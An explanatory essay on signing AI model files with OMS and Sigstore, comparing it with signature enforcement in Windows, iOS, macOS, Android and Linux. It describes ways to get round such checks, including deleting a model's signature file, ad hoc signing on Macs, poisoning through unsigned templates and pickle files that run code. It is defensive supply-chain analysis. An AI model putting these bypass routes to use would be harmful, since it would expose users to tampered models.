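# Whether AI model loaders and hubs can enforce signatures the way operating systems do

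## Model files, loaders, hubs and signatures

Model signing means attaching a digital signature to an AI model's files so that anyone who receives them can check who approved them and whether even one byte has changed. The idea comes from ordinary software. Windows, Apple's systems and Android can refuse to start a program that lacks an acceptable signature, because the program has to go through one component of the operating system before it can run. A model, by contrast, is a set of files, mostly numbers, that many unrelated programs can read, and many sites host copies of it. Whether those programs and sites could refuse unsigned models in the same way depends on how models are distributed and loaded, and on what a model's signature consists of.

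### From the developer to a running model

IBM trains Granite 3.2 2B Instruct, a small language model, and publishes it for free as a directory of files. The largest files hold the weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model. Each weight is usually stored in two bytes, so a model with 7 billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes and one with 70 billion about 140. The directory also contains a configuration file, which gives the model's dimensions, and a tokenizer, which turns text into the numbers that the model works on. Many models also come with a chat template, a text pattern into which the running program inserts the user's messages.

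IBM then uploads the directory to Hugging Face, a hub that stores models and distributes them to the public. IBM controls its account there, but Hugging Face controls the storage and therefore the bytes that visitors receive. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) observes that nothing on such hubs indicates whether an uploaded model matches what its developer meant to train. A model's name on a hub is also only a pointer, and the files it leads to can change. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) lists three ways a company can end up serving a model that nobody checked: a redirected pointer, a compromised storage account and an intercepted download.

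After the download, a library or program called a loader reads the model's files into memory so that the model can run. An inference server then keeps the model loaded and answers requests with it. On a laptop, one person picks the copy, the loader and the server, while in a company the operator of the computing cluster picks them and the download is usually automatic. KServe is a platform for serving models on Kubernetes, software that starts and supervises programs across many machines. In KServe's usual arrangement, a small helper program fetches the model from a hub or a storage account, puts it on a disk volume that the inference server can read, and exits before the server starts. The helper repeats the download for every new copy of the server. Kliukovkin, who works on KServe, found that this took about 40 minutes for a 140-gigabyte model.

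Many models involve more parties than this. Google describes three stages that often fall to separate teams or companies: one trains a large general model, another trains it further for a particular task, and a third builds the result into an application. The model passes through a hub between stages. People who run models on their own machines mostly use a quantized copy, in which someone has rounded the weights to fewer bits (often about four) so that the model takes up less memory. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, the file format used by llama.cpp and Ollama, two popular programs for running models locally. They found model files in 198 of them, from 61 publishers. Someone other than the original developer usually makes the quantized copy, and the developer's signature on the original files is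 not valid for the new ones.

### Digests, keys and certificates

A digest is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file's bytes. The common method, SHA-256, produces a 256-bit digest from a file of any size. If one byte of the file changes, the digest changes completely, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same digest. Digests are therefore good at catching accidental changes. They help against an attacker only if the user got the correct digest from somewhere the attacker could not reach, since someone who can replace a file on a website can usually replace the digest printed next to it.

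A public-key signature closes that gap. The signer creates two matching keys, keeps the private one secret and publishes the other. A program computes the signature from the private key and a digest, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that digest. But anyone with a computer can make a key pair and sign whatever they like. NYU Secure Systems Lab's *Santa's signatures part 1* (2021) compares this to signing a holiday card as "Santa Claus", which anybody can do. The user therefore has to know whose public key it is.

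A certificate is a short document in which an authority states that a given public key belongs to a given name. The authority signs the certificate with its own key, so the user must trust that key too. That key may have its own certificate from another authority, and so on up a chain. The chain ends at the trust root, which is the set of keys or authorities that a checker accepts as its starting point, often because they came with the software. Every signature check needs a trust root, so somebody has to choose it.

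The last piece is the transparency log, a public, append-only record of signatures. A company that watches the log for signatures it did not make can discover that a thief has signed something in its name, though the log does not prevent the thief from signing. Sigstore's *Security model* concedes that misbehaviour by the people who run the service might also go unnoticed if no outsider monitors the logs.

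Sigstore, a free signing service and open-source project, arose from dissatisfaction with the traditional way of signing, in which a developer creates one key pair and guards the private key for years. A thief who copies that key can sign anything in the developer's name, and the developer then has to persuade every user to reject the old key and accept the new one as genuine. Sigstore replaces the long-lived key with a login. As Sigstore describes it, the signing program creates a key pair for a single use. The developer logs in through an existing account, such as one at Google, GitHub or Microsoft, and the account provider issues a token as proof (an automated training job can present its own token). Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the new public key to the account's name. The program signs, sends the digest, signature and certificate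 to Sigstore's transparency log, Rekor, and discards the private key.

The certificate expires soon afterwards. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, which applies the scheme to models, gives the certificate a lifetime just long enough to sign one model. Users can still verify the signature after the certificate expires, because they only need to know that the model was signed while the certificate was valid, and the log entry's timestamp shows this.

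To forge signatures made with a long-lived key, an attacker has to steal the key file, and can then keep using it unnoticed. With Sigstore, the attacker has to take over the signer's login, since Fulcio will issue a certificate to whoever controls the account, but every signature that users will accept then leaves an entry in a public log. Sigstore's own keys also become a target. According to Sigstore's *Threat Model*, its trust root can consist of five keys held by different people and organisations, three of whom must sign before new top-level keys count. Kliukovkin still falls back on long-lived keys for clusters that have no internet connection and so cannot reach Sigstore's public services.

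### How the OpenSSF format signs a model

None of this is specific to AI, but the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) format was made for models. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues presented it in June 2025 in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, on behalf of the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. NVIDIA uses OMS to sign the models in its own catalogue, and IBM offers OMS signatures for its Granite models as an experimental feature. Signing takes five steps.

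1. The signing program computes a digest for every file in the model's directory. It can split very large files into pieces and work on them in parallel. It skips the bookkeeping files of Git, the version-control system that many hubs use, and the signer can exclude others.
2. It writes a manifest, a list that pairs the path of each file with its digest.
3. It puts the manifest into a standard form for claims about software, the in-toto statement.
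4. It signs the statement, so that one signature covers the whole list, and places statement and signature together in a wrapper with the name Dead Simple Signing Envelope.
5. It adds what a checker will need later (a public key, a chain of certificates, or Sigstore's certificate and log entry) and saves everything as one file, by default *model.sig*, which the developer publishes beside the model.

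Signing a manifest avoids two practical problems. If each file has its own signature, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains, somebody could combine properly signed files that were never meant to work together, such as an old configuration and new weights. If one signature covers a single enormous package, a user who needs only part of the model must still fetch and process all of it. With a manifest, the user can check just the files in use. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), adds a reason for keeping the signature in a separate file. Putting it inside the model file would require changing every existing model format, and new formats keep appearing.

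The signature protects only the files listed in the manifest. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through templates and auxiliary files, which developers often treat as minor, editable files and leave unsigned. Signing only the weights does not stop this attack. The attack cannot succeed if the developer signs the entire release and the user verifies all of it when running the model.

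### How a user checks the signature

The verifying program starts with *model.sig*. For a Sigstore signature, it traces the certificate back to the trust root, compares the name in the certificate with the name the user expects, uses the certificate's public key to test the signature over the manifest, and confirms that the transparency log contains the entry. It then computes fresh digests from the model files on disk and compares them with the signed list. Any mismatch causes the whole model to fail verification.

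Kliukovkin measured how much time hashing adds to the delivery of a 140-gigabyte model. Hashing in a separate pass after the download lengthened delivery by 53 percent, from about 37 minutes to 57, because the program had to read the whole model from disk again. Computing the digest while the bytes were arriving added less than 0.1 percent, because a single processor core can hash data much faster than the network and disk supply it.

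The expected name is the one input that the software cannot supply. The reference library for OMS lets a developer sign with default settings, but it has no default for verification because, according to Sigstore's *model_signing* documentation, "there are no sensible defaults that can be used". The user has to choose which Sigstore installation to trust (anyone can run one), which login provider to accept, and which account at that provider. Specifying only the provider would give almost no protection, since an attacker can open a GitHub account as easily as anyone else. For Granite, IBM's *Signature verification* instructions specify the account Granite.Preview@ibm.com and IBM's own login service, and a signature from any other account fails the check even if it is cryptographically valid.

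Users also have to learn the signer's name from a source that an attacker does not control. A note in the model's directory is not enough if the attacker can edit the directory. Sigstore's *The Importance of Verification* asks developers to publish the signer's identity where only trusted people can change it, and points to the Python Software Foundation, which keeps a public table of who signs each Python release. If the name matches, users know where the files came from, but not whether the model is any good or is the latest version.

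CoSAI recommends checking signatures straight after the download and, ideally, again just before the loader reads the files into memory. The second check matters because files can change on disk in the meantime.

### One changed byte and one deleted file

Suppose a developer publishes a model as three files and signs them. An attacker then gains control of the storage and changes one byte of the weights. A user downloads the directory and runs the verifying program. The digests below are invented and shortened to eight characters.

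| File | Digest in the signed manifest | Digest of the downloaded file |
|---|---|---|
| config.json | 4be1907c | 4be1907c |
| tokenizer.json | d2036fa8 | d2036fa8 |
| model.safetensors (the weights) | 91c57e3b | 0af8d264 |

The third row differs, so verification fails. In a cruder test, Red Hat deleted the configuration file from a signed copy of Granite, and the program reported a signature mismatch. The attacker could write the new digest into the manifest to hide the change, but then the developer's signature would no longer match the manifest. Signing the new manifest with another key would produce a valid signature under the wrong name, which would pass verification only for users who had not specified a name.

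A much easier way is to delete *model.sig*. The three remaining files, including the altered weights, then look exactly like a model whose developer never signed it. A user who runs the verifying program by hand, and who knows that this developer signs everything, will notice that the signature is missing. A loader with no rule about signatures will load the model just as it would with the signature in place. In *Signatures are like backups*, Gaynor writes, "Signatures don't matter, only verification matters," and compares unchecked signatures to backups that nobody has ever tried to restore.

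The remedy is to treat a missing signature as a failed one. Kliukovkin has proposed such a rule for KServe, to run inside the helper program that downloads the model. In its strict setting, the helper stops with an error and the model never starts if the signature is wrong or missing, the trust root cannot be reached, or the verifying program crashes. Engineers call this failing closed. A milder setting reports the problem but starts the model anyway. Kliukovkin intends it for a limited migration period and warns operators not to mistake it for protection. The strict setting allows an attacker who can delete *model.sig* to keep the service from starting, but Kliukovkin considers this the right tradeoff.

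## What signature enforcement means in an operating system

Kliukovkin's proposed rule for KServe would stop one helper program from delivering an unsigned model, but an engineer on the same cluster could still copy the model onto the disk some other way and start the server by hand. An operating system is supposed to prevent this kind of bypass, and computer security researchers have had a precise account of what that requires since the early 1970s.

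### The reference monitor

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, set out the idea of a reference monitor. The textbook chapter *Access Control Fundamentals* defines this as the part of an operating system that enforces its access rules. The reference monitor allows or refuses each request by a user or program to read, change or run something.

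The mechanism that enforces signatures has to meet three conditions. Every request for a file must go through it. Anyone subject to its decisions must be unable to disable it or change its rules. And it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, since otherwise they cannot know whether it meets the other two conditions.

An operating system enforces signatures if one component checks every attempt to run a program, blocks programs without an acceptable signature, and stays in place when someone tries to remove it.

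These conditions don't specify whose signatures to accept. A component that accepted any valid signature could meet all of them and still block nothing, so the trust root matters as much as the check. The component's size matters less in practice than in theory. Windows, Apple's systems and Android all have kernels with millions of lines of code, too many to test completely, but their signature rules are still useful.

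### Windows and kernel drivers

A driver is a program that lets Windows operate hardware, such as a printer. Many drivers run inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, which has full control of the machine. A malicious kernel driver could turn off any other protection, including the signature check, so Windows is stricter about kernel drivers than about ordinary programs.

A program cannot place a driver in the kernel's memory directly. The kernel has to load the file at the program's request, and a part of the kernel called Code Integrity checks the signature first. If the signature is unacceptable, Windows does not load the driver, displays a notice, and logs the refusal. The rules in Microsoft's *The Windows Driver Policy* apply only to kernel drivers, not to ordinary applications.

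*Advancing Windows driver security* (Waxman, 2026) explains why Microsoft changed its rules for acceptable driver signatures in 2026. From the early 2000s, outside certificate authorities issued driver makers certificates that Windows trusted, an arrangement known as cross-signing. The authorities vetted the makers with varying care, and a certificate guaranteed nothing about the driver's code. The makers also had to guard their own private keys, some of which were stolen. Microsoft retired the programme in 2021 and all the certificates have since expired, but Windows continued to trust many of the drivers signed with them.

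The April 2026 update ended that trust by default on recent versions of Windows 11 and on Windows Server 2025. A driver now normally needs a signature from Microsoft. Before signing, Microsoft vets the company, scans the driver for malware and requires compatibility test results. Microsoft keeps the signing keys. It also drew up a list of exceptions for reputable older drivers, using two years of data on billions of driver loads.

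Before enforcing the new rule on a PC, Windows runs in an evaluation mode for at least 250 hours of use and three restarts (Microsoft started with 100 hours). In this mode, it records the drivers it would have blocked but still loads them. Each time it loads such a driver, both counts reset to zero. A PC that regularly uses an old scanner with an unlisted driver may therefore never reach enforcement. In effect, Microsoft enforces the rule only on machines where it does not expect the rule to break anything.

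Once the rule is in force, nobody can exempt an individual driver, but an administrator can turn off the whole policy. Since the July 2026 update, this takes one command and a restart. Before then, the administrator had to disable Secure Boot, a check on the software that starts the machine, in the PC's firmware and then delete the policy files by hand. Microsoft required these steps to stop malicious software with administrator rights from tampering with the policy. The new procedure is much easier for owners, and presumably for malicious software as well. With the policy off, Windows accepts cross-signed drivers again but still requires every driver to have a signature.

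Older versions of Windows had less visible exceptions. Chappell's *Back Doors for Cross-Signed Drivers* describes four undocumented settings that could make Windows 10 accept cross-signed drivers where its documentation required Microsoft's own signature. Anyone with administrator rights could change them. The Windows check meets Anderson's first condition well, at least for drivers, because the kernel controls what enters its own memory. It resists tampering by ordinary programs but not by an administrator.

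### iPhones

An iPhone begins checking signatures before its operating system starts, in a procedure called secure boot. The processor first runs a small program in read-only memory, which Apple builds into the chip during manufacture along with its root certificate. According to Y-Security's *iOS Platform Overview*, which describes iPhones of its time, this program checks the signature on a first loading program, which checks a second one called iBoot, which checks the kernel. A modified kernel fails the last check and does not start.

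The kernel then extends the chain of trust to apps. According to Apple's *App code signing process in iOS, iPadOS, tvOS, visionOS, and watchOS*, all executable code must be signed with an Apple-issued certificate. Apple verifies a developer's real-world identity before issuing one and reviews each app before offering it in the App Store.

A check at launch would not be enough, since a signed app could load something else afterwards. Apple closes this route in several places:

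- An app may load code libraries only from Apple or from the same developer. The kernel recognises the developer by a ten-character identifier taken from the certificate.
- While an app runs, the system checks the signature on each page of executable memory (a page is a small block) as it loads, as described in Apple's *Intro to app security for iOS and iPadOS*.
- An app cannot ordinarily write new instructions into memory and then run them. Apple reserves the permission for this and has the kernel check for it.

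These checks concern code that the processor executes directly, which leaves out data files and many scripts.

Apple also controls the exceptions to the App Store. An eligible business can write apps for its own employees, and an iPhone must get confirmation from Apple the first time it opens one. In the European Union, people can install apps from outside the App Store, but the code still needs a certificate from Apple. An ordinary iPhone has no setting that waives this requirement.

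### Macs

Apple's rule for the Mac is much more permissive. When a user opens a downloaded app, a component called Gatekeeper checks that an identified developer signed it, that nobody has altered it, and that Apple has notarised it, meaning it has scanned the app for known malware. If the app fails, the user can go to the security settings, click "Open Anyway" and confirm, as Apple's *Review Gatekeeper security technology and runtime protection* explains. The Mac then saves the app as an exception. Until 2024, users could override Gatekeeper by Control-clicking the app, but Apple removed that shortcut, as MacRumors' *macOS Sequoia Makes It Harder to Override Gatekeeper Security* (2024) reported.

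Whether Gatekeeper requires notarisation depends largely on a quarantine mark that web browsers and Apple's AirDrop attach to the files they receive. If an app lacks the mark, Gatekeeper still checks whether it is notarised but lets it run even if it isn't. This allows people to use programs they have built themselves, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *Gatekeeper and notarization in Sequoia* (2024).

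The Eclectic Light Company's *Can you disable Gatekeeper and XProtect?* (2026) tested macOS 26.6 and found that users cannot disable Gatekeeper completely, although Apple states that they can. The command that once disabled it now only makes available an "Anywhere" setting, which admits signed apps that Apple has not notarised. A follow-up, The Eclectic Light Company's *How can you run code that hasn’t been notarised?* (2026), tried three doctored apps on fresh virtual machines: one whose signature no longer matched its contents, one with no signature, and one with an "ad hoc" signature, which anyone can make and which names no developer.

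| App | In quarantine, normal settings | In quarantine, "Anywhere" allowed | Not in quarantine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken signature | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| No signature | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Ad hoc signature | Blocked | Runs after a warning | Runs without a warning |

So a Mac with an Apple processor requires an intact signature, and none of the settings in the tests removed that requirement. But anybody can meet it in a moment with an ad hoc signature. Gatekeeper is the part that checks who signed, and the user can override it. These results are for macOS 26. Apple released macOS 27 in September (Tsai, 2026, *macOS 27 Golden Gate*), and details may have changed.

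### Android and the developer's own key

Android's installer rejects unsigned apps, but for most of Android's history it accepted signatures made with any key. Developers can create their own certificates without approval, and Android does not check them against a certificate authority, according to the Android Open Source Project.

A signature like this ties later versions of an app to the first one, but does not reveal who the developer is. According to the older developer guide *Signing Your Applications*, Android accepts an update only if its certificate matches that of the installed version. A criminal can therefore publish a new app that looks like a bank's, but cannot replace the bank's app on someone's phone without the bank's key.

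Android also guards against deleted signatures. An app package can carry both an older type of signature, which leaves parts of the package unprotected, and a newer type, which covers the whole file. An attacker might delete the newer signature to make the phone fall back on the older one. But the older signature records that the newer one existed, so phones with Android 7 or later reject the package.

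Google (2025) announced that developers would have to verify their identity, and compared this to an ID check. It was concerned about criminals who return under another name as soon as it removes a harmful app. *Android developer verification* (2026) reports that Google found over 90 times more malware from sideloaded sources, meaning those outside its app store, than on Google Play.

The developer keeps the same signing key. As laid out in Google's *Register on Android Developer Console*, a developer who distributes apps outside Google Play takes these steps:

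1. The developer verifies their identity with Google.
2. They register the app's package name, a unique identifier such as com.example.app, along with the digest of the certificate for their signing key.
3. If the name is already in use, they sign a test package to prove that they hold the private key.

If several developers already use the same name, Google gives priority to the one whose key accounts for more than half of all known installations. A Google service on the phone checks whether an app belongs to a verified developer before the app installs.

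The rule took effect on 30 September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. It covers seven app stores on Google-certified devices running Android 7 or later, according to *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here* (Keverenge, 2026). From January 2027 it will apply worldwide, first to the same seven stores and then, over several months, to every source of apps, according to *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (Pogorelec, 2026). Google says registered apps already make up more than 99 percent of installations. Students and hobbyists can avoid the government ID check if they share their apps with no more than 50 devices.

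Users can still install an unregistered app in two ways. They can use adb, a developer tool that installs apps from a connected computer, or follow a procedure described in Google's *Android developer verification balancing openness and choice with safety*. In that procedure, the user turns on developer mode, confirms that nobody is coaching them, restarts the phone, waits a day and then proves their identity with a fingerprint, face or PIN. After that they can allow unregistered apps for seven days or indefinitely. Google designed the delay to defeat scammers who keep victims on the phone and press them to act at once.

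### Protective rules, binding rules and secure boot

Gatekeeper, the Windows driver policy and Google's developer verification all have documented ways for the owner to bypass them. They are protective rules, made for people who do not want to run malicious software. The iPhone's rule is binding, because it applies even to an owner who understands the risk and wants to run the program anyway.

The effort an override takes does not change the kind of rule being overridden. Android's one-day wait is more of a nuisance than a Windows command, but the owner decides in both cases. If a company removes the "Open Anyway" option from Macs it owns and manages, its employees must follow the rule, but the company can still change it.

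A protective rule has to withstand tampering by whoever altered the file, and ideally by any malicious program already on the machine, but it does not have to withstand the user. A binding rule has to withstand the machine's owner, who is much harder to stop because they have the machine in hand, know all the passwords and can take as long as they like.

Secure boot lets an operating system enforce a signature rule even against such an owner. A kernel can protect its own signature check only while it is running. Without secure boot, the owner could switch the machine off, install a copy of the operating system with the check removed, and restart it. Secure boot prevents the altered copy from starting, because the chain of checks begins with code in the chip that the owner cannot rewrite. It does not fix flaws in correctly signed software, which attackers do find.

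The same signature enforcement technology can restrict a device's owner or serve them, depending on who controls the keys and who can turn enforcement off. Apple controls both on an iPhone, so it can overrule the owner. On a PC where the owner can turn Secure Boot off, it helps to protect Windows from malware but doesn't restrict the owner. Some organisations control their PCs' Secure Boot keys, and Waxman explains that they can use them to sign a policy that adds their own driver signers to those Windows accepts by default. They can then run confidential drivers that Microsoft has never seen.

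### The argument against enforceable model signatures

Anyone who has followed these cases and then looks at how people obtain and run AI models might reasonably conclude that signatures on models are unenforceable. The argument runs as follows:

1. Enforcement needs a component that every load passes through.
2. The person loading the file must be unable to remove that component.
3. The approval of the accepted signers must mean something.
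4. Model distribution has none of these, so nobody can enforce signatures on models.

The first two premises correspond to Anderson's requirements that the check always run and that nobody tamper with it. The third comes from the trust root. The premises are not all equally necessary, because a protective rule requires less than a binding one.

**Premise 1** applies to both kinds of rule, but its scope differs greatly. A protective rule has to cover only the loads that a willing user actually makes. If a company fetches all its models through one helper program and wants protection from tampered files, a check in that program may be enough. A binding rule has to cover every program that could read the file, including one the user writes to avoid the check. The iPhone can enforce a binding rule because its kernel controls which memory the processor may execute, whereas any suitable program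 can read a model's weights.

Only a rule that users cannot override needs **premise 2** as stated. Mac users can override Gatekeeper, but it still protects them from tampered downloads they don't want to run. That protection depends on a weaker condition, that the attacker who sends the file cannot turn the check off.

**Premise 3** is necessary for both protection and a binding rule, but "mean something" has a different sense in each. For protection, users can choose which signers to accept, as someone does who accepts only IBM's account as the signer for Granite. Even a self-made key has some value here, as Android's treatment of updates shows. Self-made keys are useless for a binding rule, because the person the rule is meant to stop could sign the model and carry on, much as a Mac user can with an ad hoc signature. A binding rule therefore needs an authority that decides whose signatures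 count and is willing to refuse some of them.

Premise 4 is a sweeping empirical claim that treats the distribution of models as a single system, in which one missing component anywhere defeats enforcement everywhere. Nobody judges operating systems this way. An iPhone enforces its rule even if the laptop next to it runs unsigned programs, and Windows enforces its driver policy even if another system has none. The premise could be true of models in general but false of a particular company's cluster or a particular kind of device.

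That reply works better for protective rules than for binding ones. A company can protect its own machines even if other people's machines have no check. Apple can control how people use an iPhone app by controlling the devices, because the app is of little use without an Apple device. But model weights will run on almost any computer with enough memory, so someone blocked on one machine can move the files to another.

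## Why operating systems treat model weights as data

Starting a program requires a special request to the kernel, which can check the program's signature while handling that request. A model's weights can be loaded with the same kind of request that opens a photograph. Running a model with llama.cpp on Linux illustrates the difference.

### Executing a program and reading a file

The user's command sends the kernel a request, called *execve*, that names the llama.cpp program file. The kernel checks that the user may execute the file, applies any security rules the administrator has set, and loads the program's machine instructions into executable memory. The program must also request executable memory for any code libraries it needs. A signature rule attached to these requests therefore applies automatically to every compiled program or library loaded from a file.

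Once llama.cpp is running, it opens the weights file. The kernel checks that the user may read the file, then loads the bytes into ordinary memory, which the processor can read but not execute. The request doesn't specify what the bytes are for, so the kernel handles a 14-gigabyte model the same way it would handle a 14-gigabyte video. llama.cpp then uses its own instructions to calculate with the weights, and the processor never executes the weights themselves.

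### Scripts and their interpreters

Operating systems already had this problem with scripts. A script is a text file of commands that another program, the interpreter, reads and carries out. If a user runs a script directly by typing `./script.sh`, the kernel is asked to execute that file and can check it. If the user types `sh script.sh`, the kernel is asked to execute `sh`, a standard program that any sensible policy allows, and `sh` then reads the script as it would any other text.

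CLIP OS, a hardened version of Linux from the French government, handled this for more than a decade with modified interpreters and a modified kernel, as Salaün (2024) explains in *exec*. Salaün redesigned the mechanism for ordinary Linux, which has included it since version 6.14. The interpreter opens the script and sends the kernel an execution request with the AT_EXECVE_CHECK flag. The kernel applies the same rules as for a real execution, then reports the result without running anything. If the script fails the check, the interpreter is supposed to refuse it.

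The Linux kernel documentation's *Executability check* (2024) describes two settings that control how strict the interpreter should be. One restricts it to running files that pass the check. The other blocks commands typed in or passed as text, since a user could otherwise paste in the contents of a forbidden script. Both settings are off by default. Even then, interpreters should perform the check and ignore the result, so that administrators can see in the logs what a strict rule would break.

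All of this relies on the interpreter to perform the check, because the kernel cannot detect an interpreter that skips it. A contributor proposed in *Adding support for Linux IMA (Integrity Measurement Architecture) and Linux executability secure* that Python adopt the mechanism. A developer replied that this would probably not be considered, partly because it would imply a promise of completeness that the project lacks the staff to keep. An organisation can still build its own version of Python with the check added.

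Even an interpreter that cooperates by checking scripts before running them leaves a small gap, because somebody can change a script after it passes the check. The kernel blocks such changes when it executes a script directly. *Add O_DENY_WRITE (complement AT_EXECVE_CHECK)*, a proposal from August 2025, would let interpreters block them too.

Windows has a similar arrangement. PowerShell, its main scripting program, checks each script with the Windows application control system and runs unapproved ones in a restricted mode. According to Microsoft's *Script enforcement with Windows Defender Application Control (WDAC)*, the interpreter does the enforcing, so Windows may log a script as "blocked" when the interpreter has not fully stopped it. Many Python interpreters from other companies don't check scripts with the system, so an administrator who allows one of them to run also allows every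 script that anyone runs with it.

A model loader is much like an interpreter, since it reads a file that determines what it will do. It could use the Linux kernel's check today, because the check does not depend on the file's format. The administrator would have to mark the weights as executable, which is odd but possible.

The kernel's developers did not have weights in mind, though. Their documentation says interpreters should check files that contain executable code, but it treats a web browser's JavaScript engine as a special case because the browser should already confine scripts to protect the user's system. Weights are even more confined, because they only supply numbers to a fixed calculation. By that standard, a loader has no particular reason to check them with the kernel.

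### What Linux can check in any file

Linux can also check files that nobody intends to execute. Three of its mechanisms matter here, and they do rather different jobs.

The Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) can check a file's signature when a program opens the file for reading. The file system stores the signature in a small record alongside the file. If a rule covers the file and the signature is wrong or missing, the kernel can refuse to open it. The rule must explicitly require a signature, because IMA otherwise accepts a plain digest, which doesn't identify a signer. The IMA documentation's *Policy Syntax* lets rules select files by features such as their owner, their file system, and the account of the program opening them, but not by their path. The default checking rules in the Linux kernel documentation (2008) cover files owned by the administrator account and skip file systems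 that exist only in memory.

fs-verity checks a file piece by piece as programs read it, which suits very large files. For a 140-gigabyte model, Linux divides the file into about 34 million blocks of 4,096 bytes and computes a digest of each. A block holds 128 digests, so the digests fill about 267,000 blocks. Linux then computes digests of those blocks and repeats the process, filling about 2,100 blocks, then 17, then one. The digest of that last block depends on every byte of the model.

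The tree takes about 1.1 gigabytes. When a program reads part of the model, the kernel checks that part against the tree, and the read fails if the part has changed. Building the tree requires processing the entire file once, but afterwards a program can get the file's overall digest almost immediately and check a signature on it. This avoids most of the repeated hashing that made Kliukovkin's separate checking pass slow.

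However, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *fs-verity*, the feature does not force any file to have this protection. Copies of a protected file don't keep it. An attacker can therefore remove the check by replacing the protected model with an ordinary file, unless the loader or another kernel rule requires the check.

**Integrity Policy Enforcement (IPE)** decides which files the Linux kernel may accept for particular operations. A policy might allow programs to run only if they come from a signed disk volume or have a valid fs-verity signature. The operations IPE can control, as listed in the Linux kernel administrators' guide *Integrity Policy Enforcement (IPE)*, are running programs, loading kernel modules and firmware, starting a replacement kernel, and loading certain policies and certificates, and do not include ordinary reads.

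That is a little surprising, because IPE grew out of a project to build a locked-down system in which certain critical data files had to pass an integrity check before anyone could read them. According to the developers' notes, also titled *Integrity Policy Enforcement (IPE)*, a locked-down system can require every program to pass a check, but it can't require the same of every file that is read, because programs constantly work with files that change, such as logs. A rule about reading therefore needs some way to select the files it covers.

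### A kernel that refuses unsigned weights

If Linux's developers wanted the kernel to refuse to open any weights file without an acceptable signature, they would first have to specify which files contain weights.

The simplest way for an operating system to identify weights files is by name, checking the signature of every file that ends in `.safetensors` or `.gguf`, two common extensions. A user can defeat this by renaming the file. Inspecting the contents is only slightly better. GGUF files begin with the letters "GGUF", but a user can compress the file, encrypt it or change those four letters, then adjust the loader to match.

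The kernel could instead identify weights files by a label that an administrator attaches to each one. This protects against someone who can't change labels. But the person who downloads a model onto their own computer decides what label it gets, if any. A stranger could also remove the labels by taking out the disk and editing it on another machine. This is one reason IPE's developers decided against relying on IMA for their original system.

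A more promising approach is to check files based on which program reads them. An operator can give the inference server its own account and configure IMA to require a signature on every file that account opens for reading. Renaming the weights then doesn't avoid the check. The operator also has to sign the configuration and anything else the server reads, but that is manageable on a dedicated machine. This rule would offer good protection against an attacker who tampers with stored weights, since the attacker usually can't choose which account will read them. It would not stop the machine's owner, who could start the server under a different account.

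None of these rules applies when a program downloads weights over the network straight into memory, because there is no file. The kernel handles the incoming data, but it is usually encrypted, and only the program can decrypt it.

Code that arrives this way is easier to stop than weights are. The program must request executable memory before it can run the new code. IPE treats executable memory that isn't backed by a file as failing every trust test, so a strict policy refuses the request. Weights need only ordinary memory, which every program uses constantly. To block weights the same way, the kernel would have to refuse ordinary memory to every program.

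The remaining option is to require loaders to perform the check themselves. Many loaders are open source, so a user can delete the check and rebuild the program. The kernel can block the altered loader because it is unsigned. But if the machine also has an approved copy of Python that runs any script, the user can instead write a basic loader in a few hundred lines of Python.

The scheme does work on a device where somebody has closed all these routes. Imagine a hospital scanner that uses a model to flag suspicious images:

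1. Secure boot ensures that the scanner starts only with the manufacturer's kernel.
2. The kernel runs only programs from a signed, read-only disk volume.
3. The one loader on that volume accepts weights only from the same volume, and has no function for fetching them from elsewhere.
4. The scanner has no interpreter that accepts outside scripts or typed commands.

The kernel in this scanner still can't recognise a weights file, but the only loader it allows to run is one that refuses unapproved weights. The Linux kernel documentation recommends IPE for devices like this, which have a fixed purpose and an owner who supplies all the software. IPE is meant to resist even malicious users with physical access, but it does not protect against flaws in the kernel or a dishonest developer who holds a signing certificate.

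According to the same guide, general-purpose computers are a long way from this, partly because Linux distributions mostly sign their software packages but not the individual files inside them. IPE would therefore block much of what people normally install.

### Model files that contain code

Many model files do not fit the description given so far, in which the file holds only numbers and the loader holds all the code. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, distinguish formats that store code objects directly from formats that describe a model as data. Each of the five widely used machine learning frameworks they examined had at least one documented way of saving a model that lets the file run arbitrary code by design.

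The best-known example is pickle, Python's general format for saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, such as creating a list or calling a named function with given arguments. Python needs function calls to restore complicated objects, but an attacker can use one to run operating system commands. Anyone who loads the file without restrictions then runs the attacker's command with their own account's permissions. The kernel still receives only a request from Python to read a file.

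Safetensors, a format from Hugging Face, leaves no room for such instructions. The file begins with eight bytes that give the length of a header. The header lists each block of weights with its name, number type, dimensions and position in the file. Everything after the header is numbers, which the loader copies into memory. (A bug in a loader can still turn harmless-looking data into running code, as a 2025 flaw in how Keras, another framework, loaded its own format demonstrated.)

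A model's weights alone don't specify the calculation. The loader also needs code for the model's architecture, which sets the order in which the program combines the weights with the input. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* that sharing only weights makes loading less dangerous but shifts the need for trust to this separately supplied code.

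The code for an established architecture usually comes with the loader library. For a new architecture, developers often put Python files in the model's repository and point to them in the configuration file. Transformers, Hugging Face's loader library, downloads and runs those files if the user permits it. PyTorch Hub, which loads models from the code-sharing site GitHub, always runs such code because it builds each model with a script from the publisher's repository. Loading a model in either of these ways runs the publisher's code, even if the weight files are safe.

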